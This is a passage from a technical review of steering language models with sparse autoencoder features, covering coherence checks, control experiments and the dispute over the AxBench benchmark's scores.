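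Scoring steered text by how hard it is for the unsteered model to predict was an even worse test of coherence, because a coherent change of style is harder to predict than repetitive text. The contemplative answers scored 6.8 times as high as unsteered ones, but a string of words separated by commas scored only 1.3 times as high.

Before running the joint test on Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen predicted damage only when adding the three features, but it appeared in both directions. They also predicted that the text would keep its diversity, which instead fell to 0.30 and 0.42. Text had stayed coherent up to a strength of 10 when steering a single feature, but it did not when steering all three.

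Their rule for detecting a change of style, also fixed in advance, did no better. They applied it to 50 Qwen features and 12,000 answers. It flagged one feature, whose output was the comma-separated string, and missed the "AI self-disclaimer" feature. They therefore don't estimate how common such changes are.

A follow-up covered the ten cases with the largest shifts in vocabulary among those that passed an improved check for broken text. Labelers described each case without knowing which answers were steered, and two other judges then tried to refute each description. All twenty judgments were that the text had broken down. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature at +500 had ranked second by vocabulary shift, so it was apparently among the rejected cases. The judges were told to refute by default, which favors rejection, but Gemma's change to "we" is still the more convincing example.

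### Controls for a steering test

Each control rules out a different mistake.

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Crediting the feature with what any push of that size would do |
| Random features from the same SAE | Crediting the feature with what most SAE features would do |
| Both signs | Mistaking disruption for a specific effect, if adding and subtracting change the behavior in the same way |
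| Several strengths, including a natural one | Missing an effect at a weak dose, or relying on one that appears only far outside the natural range |
| Unrelated prompts | Overlooking general damage, or a style that now appears everywhere |
| More than one coherence measure | Counting broken text as a change in behavior |
| Judges who don't know the condition | Seeing the expected concept because a label suggested it |

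Lin and colleagues steered a reasoning model based on Llama 8B with features that respond to a wide stretch of context, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 4.6 percentage points. Steering with random features as a control raised it by 3.6 points, so only about one point could be attributed to the choice of features.

### The dispute over AxBench

*AxBench* tests whether steering can make a model include a given concept in its answers. For each of four combinations of Gemma 2 model and layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from automatically generated labels of SAE features. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0.

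SAE features scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model to mention the concept and 0.615 for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Adding the difference between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept scored 0.239. Several other methods did worse than SAEs, including linear probes at 0.098.

The benchmark tests a feature's label together with its direction, so a wrong label lowers the score even if the direction has a clear effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labeled examples, but this scored slightly lower, at 0.157.

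Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. But the original benchmark scores were 0.191 and 0.140, so other differences in the set-up account for about three-quarters of the total gain over the benchmark at layer 31. Removing a feature also removes its concept from the SAE average, while the competing methods' scores still cover all the concepts.

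In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied to the benchmark with a different way of choosing and labeling features. They searched posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums for features that fired often on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and rarely on others.

| | Original benchmark | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Sampled from those with automatic labels | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag on each forum, after an output-score filter |
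| Labels | A language model's descriptions | Tags that users gave their posts |
| Intervention | Adds the decoder direction | Clamps the feature and keeps the reconstruction error |
| Strength | Chosen for each concept from 14 factors | Chosen for each feature and tag from 20 values |
| Test | Five instructions to choose the strength, five to measure the score | 20 instructions with repeated cross-validation |

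On several forums, the features scored about as high as the benchmark's figure for LoRA and well above its figures for SAEs and the difference in averages, but prompting still scored higher. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on the new labels. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the automatic ones, which suggests that the new labels are easier concepts and that LoRA might have improved too.

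They say that the original benchmark used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so tuning each feature's strength can't explain the gap. Clamping isn't an obvious explanation either, since it roughly halved the SAE score in the original benchmark, to 0.088. That drop is odd, because clamping and addition should be identical wherever the feature is off. However, the benchmark's clamping formula, as printed, subtracts the feature's score without applying the threshold, which would change the hidden state even where the feature is off.

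The rating for the concept alone is the most useful result for validating features. With the new labels, steering with features came close to prompting on this rating, so the labels usually described what the features produced. Dropping the output-score filter made little difference, even though the remaining steps use only information about when features fire. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking those with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to choose features for steering.

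The reply covers the 50 best matches per forum from SAEs with about 131,000 features, so it shows what careful selection can find rather than how a typical feature behaves. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so even when a feature's firing closely matches a tag, researchers still need to test whether it steers each new model.
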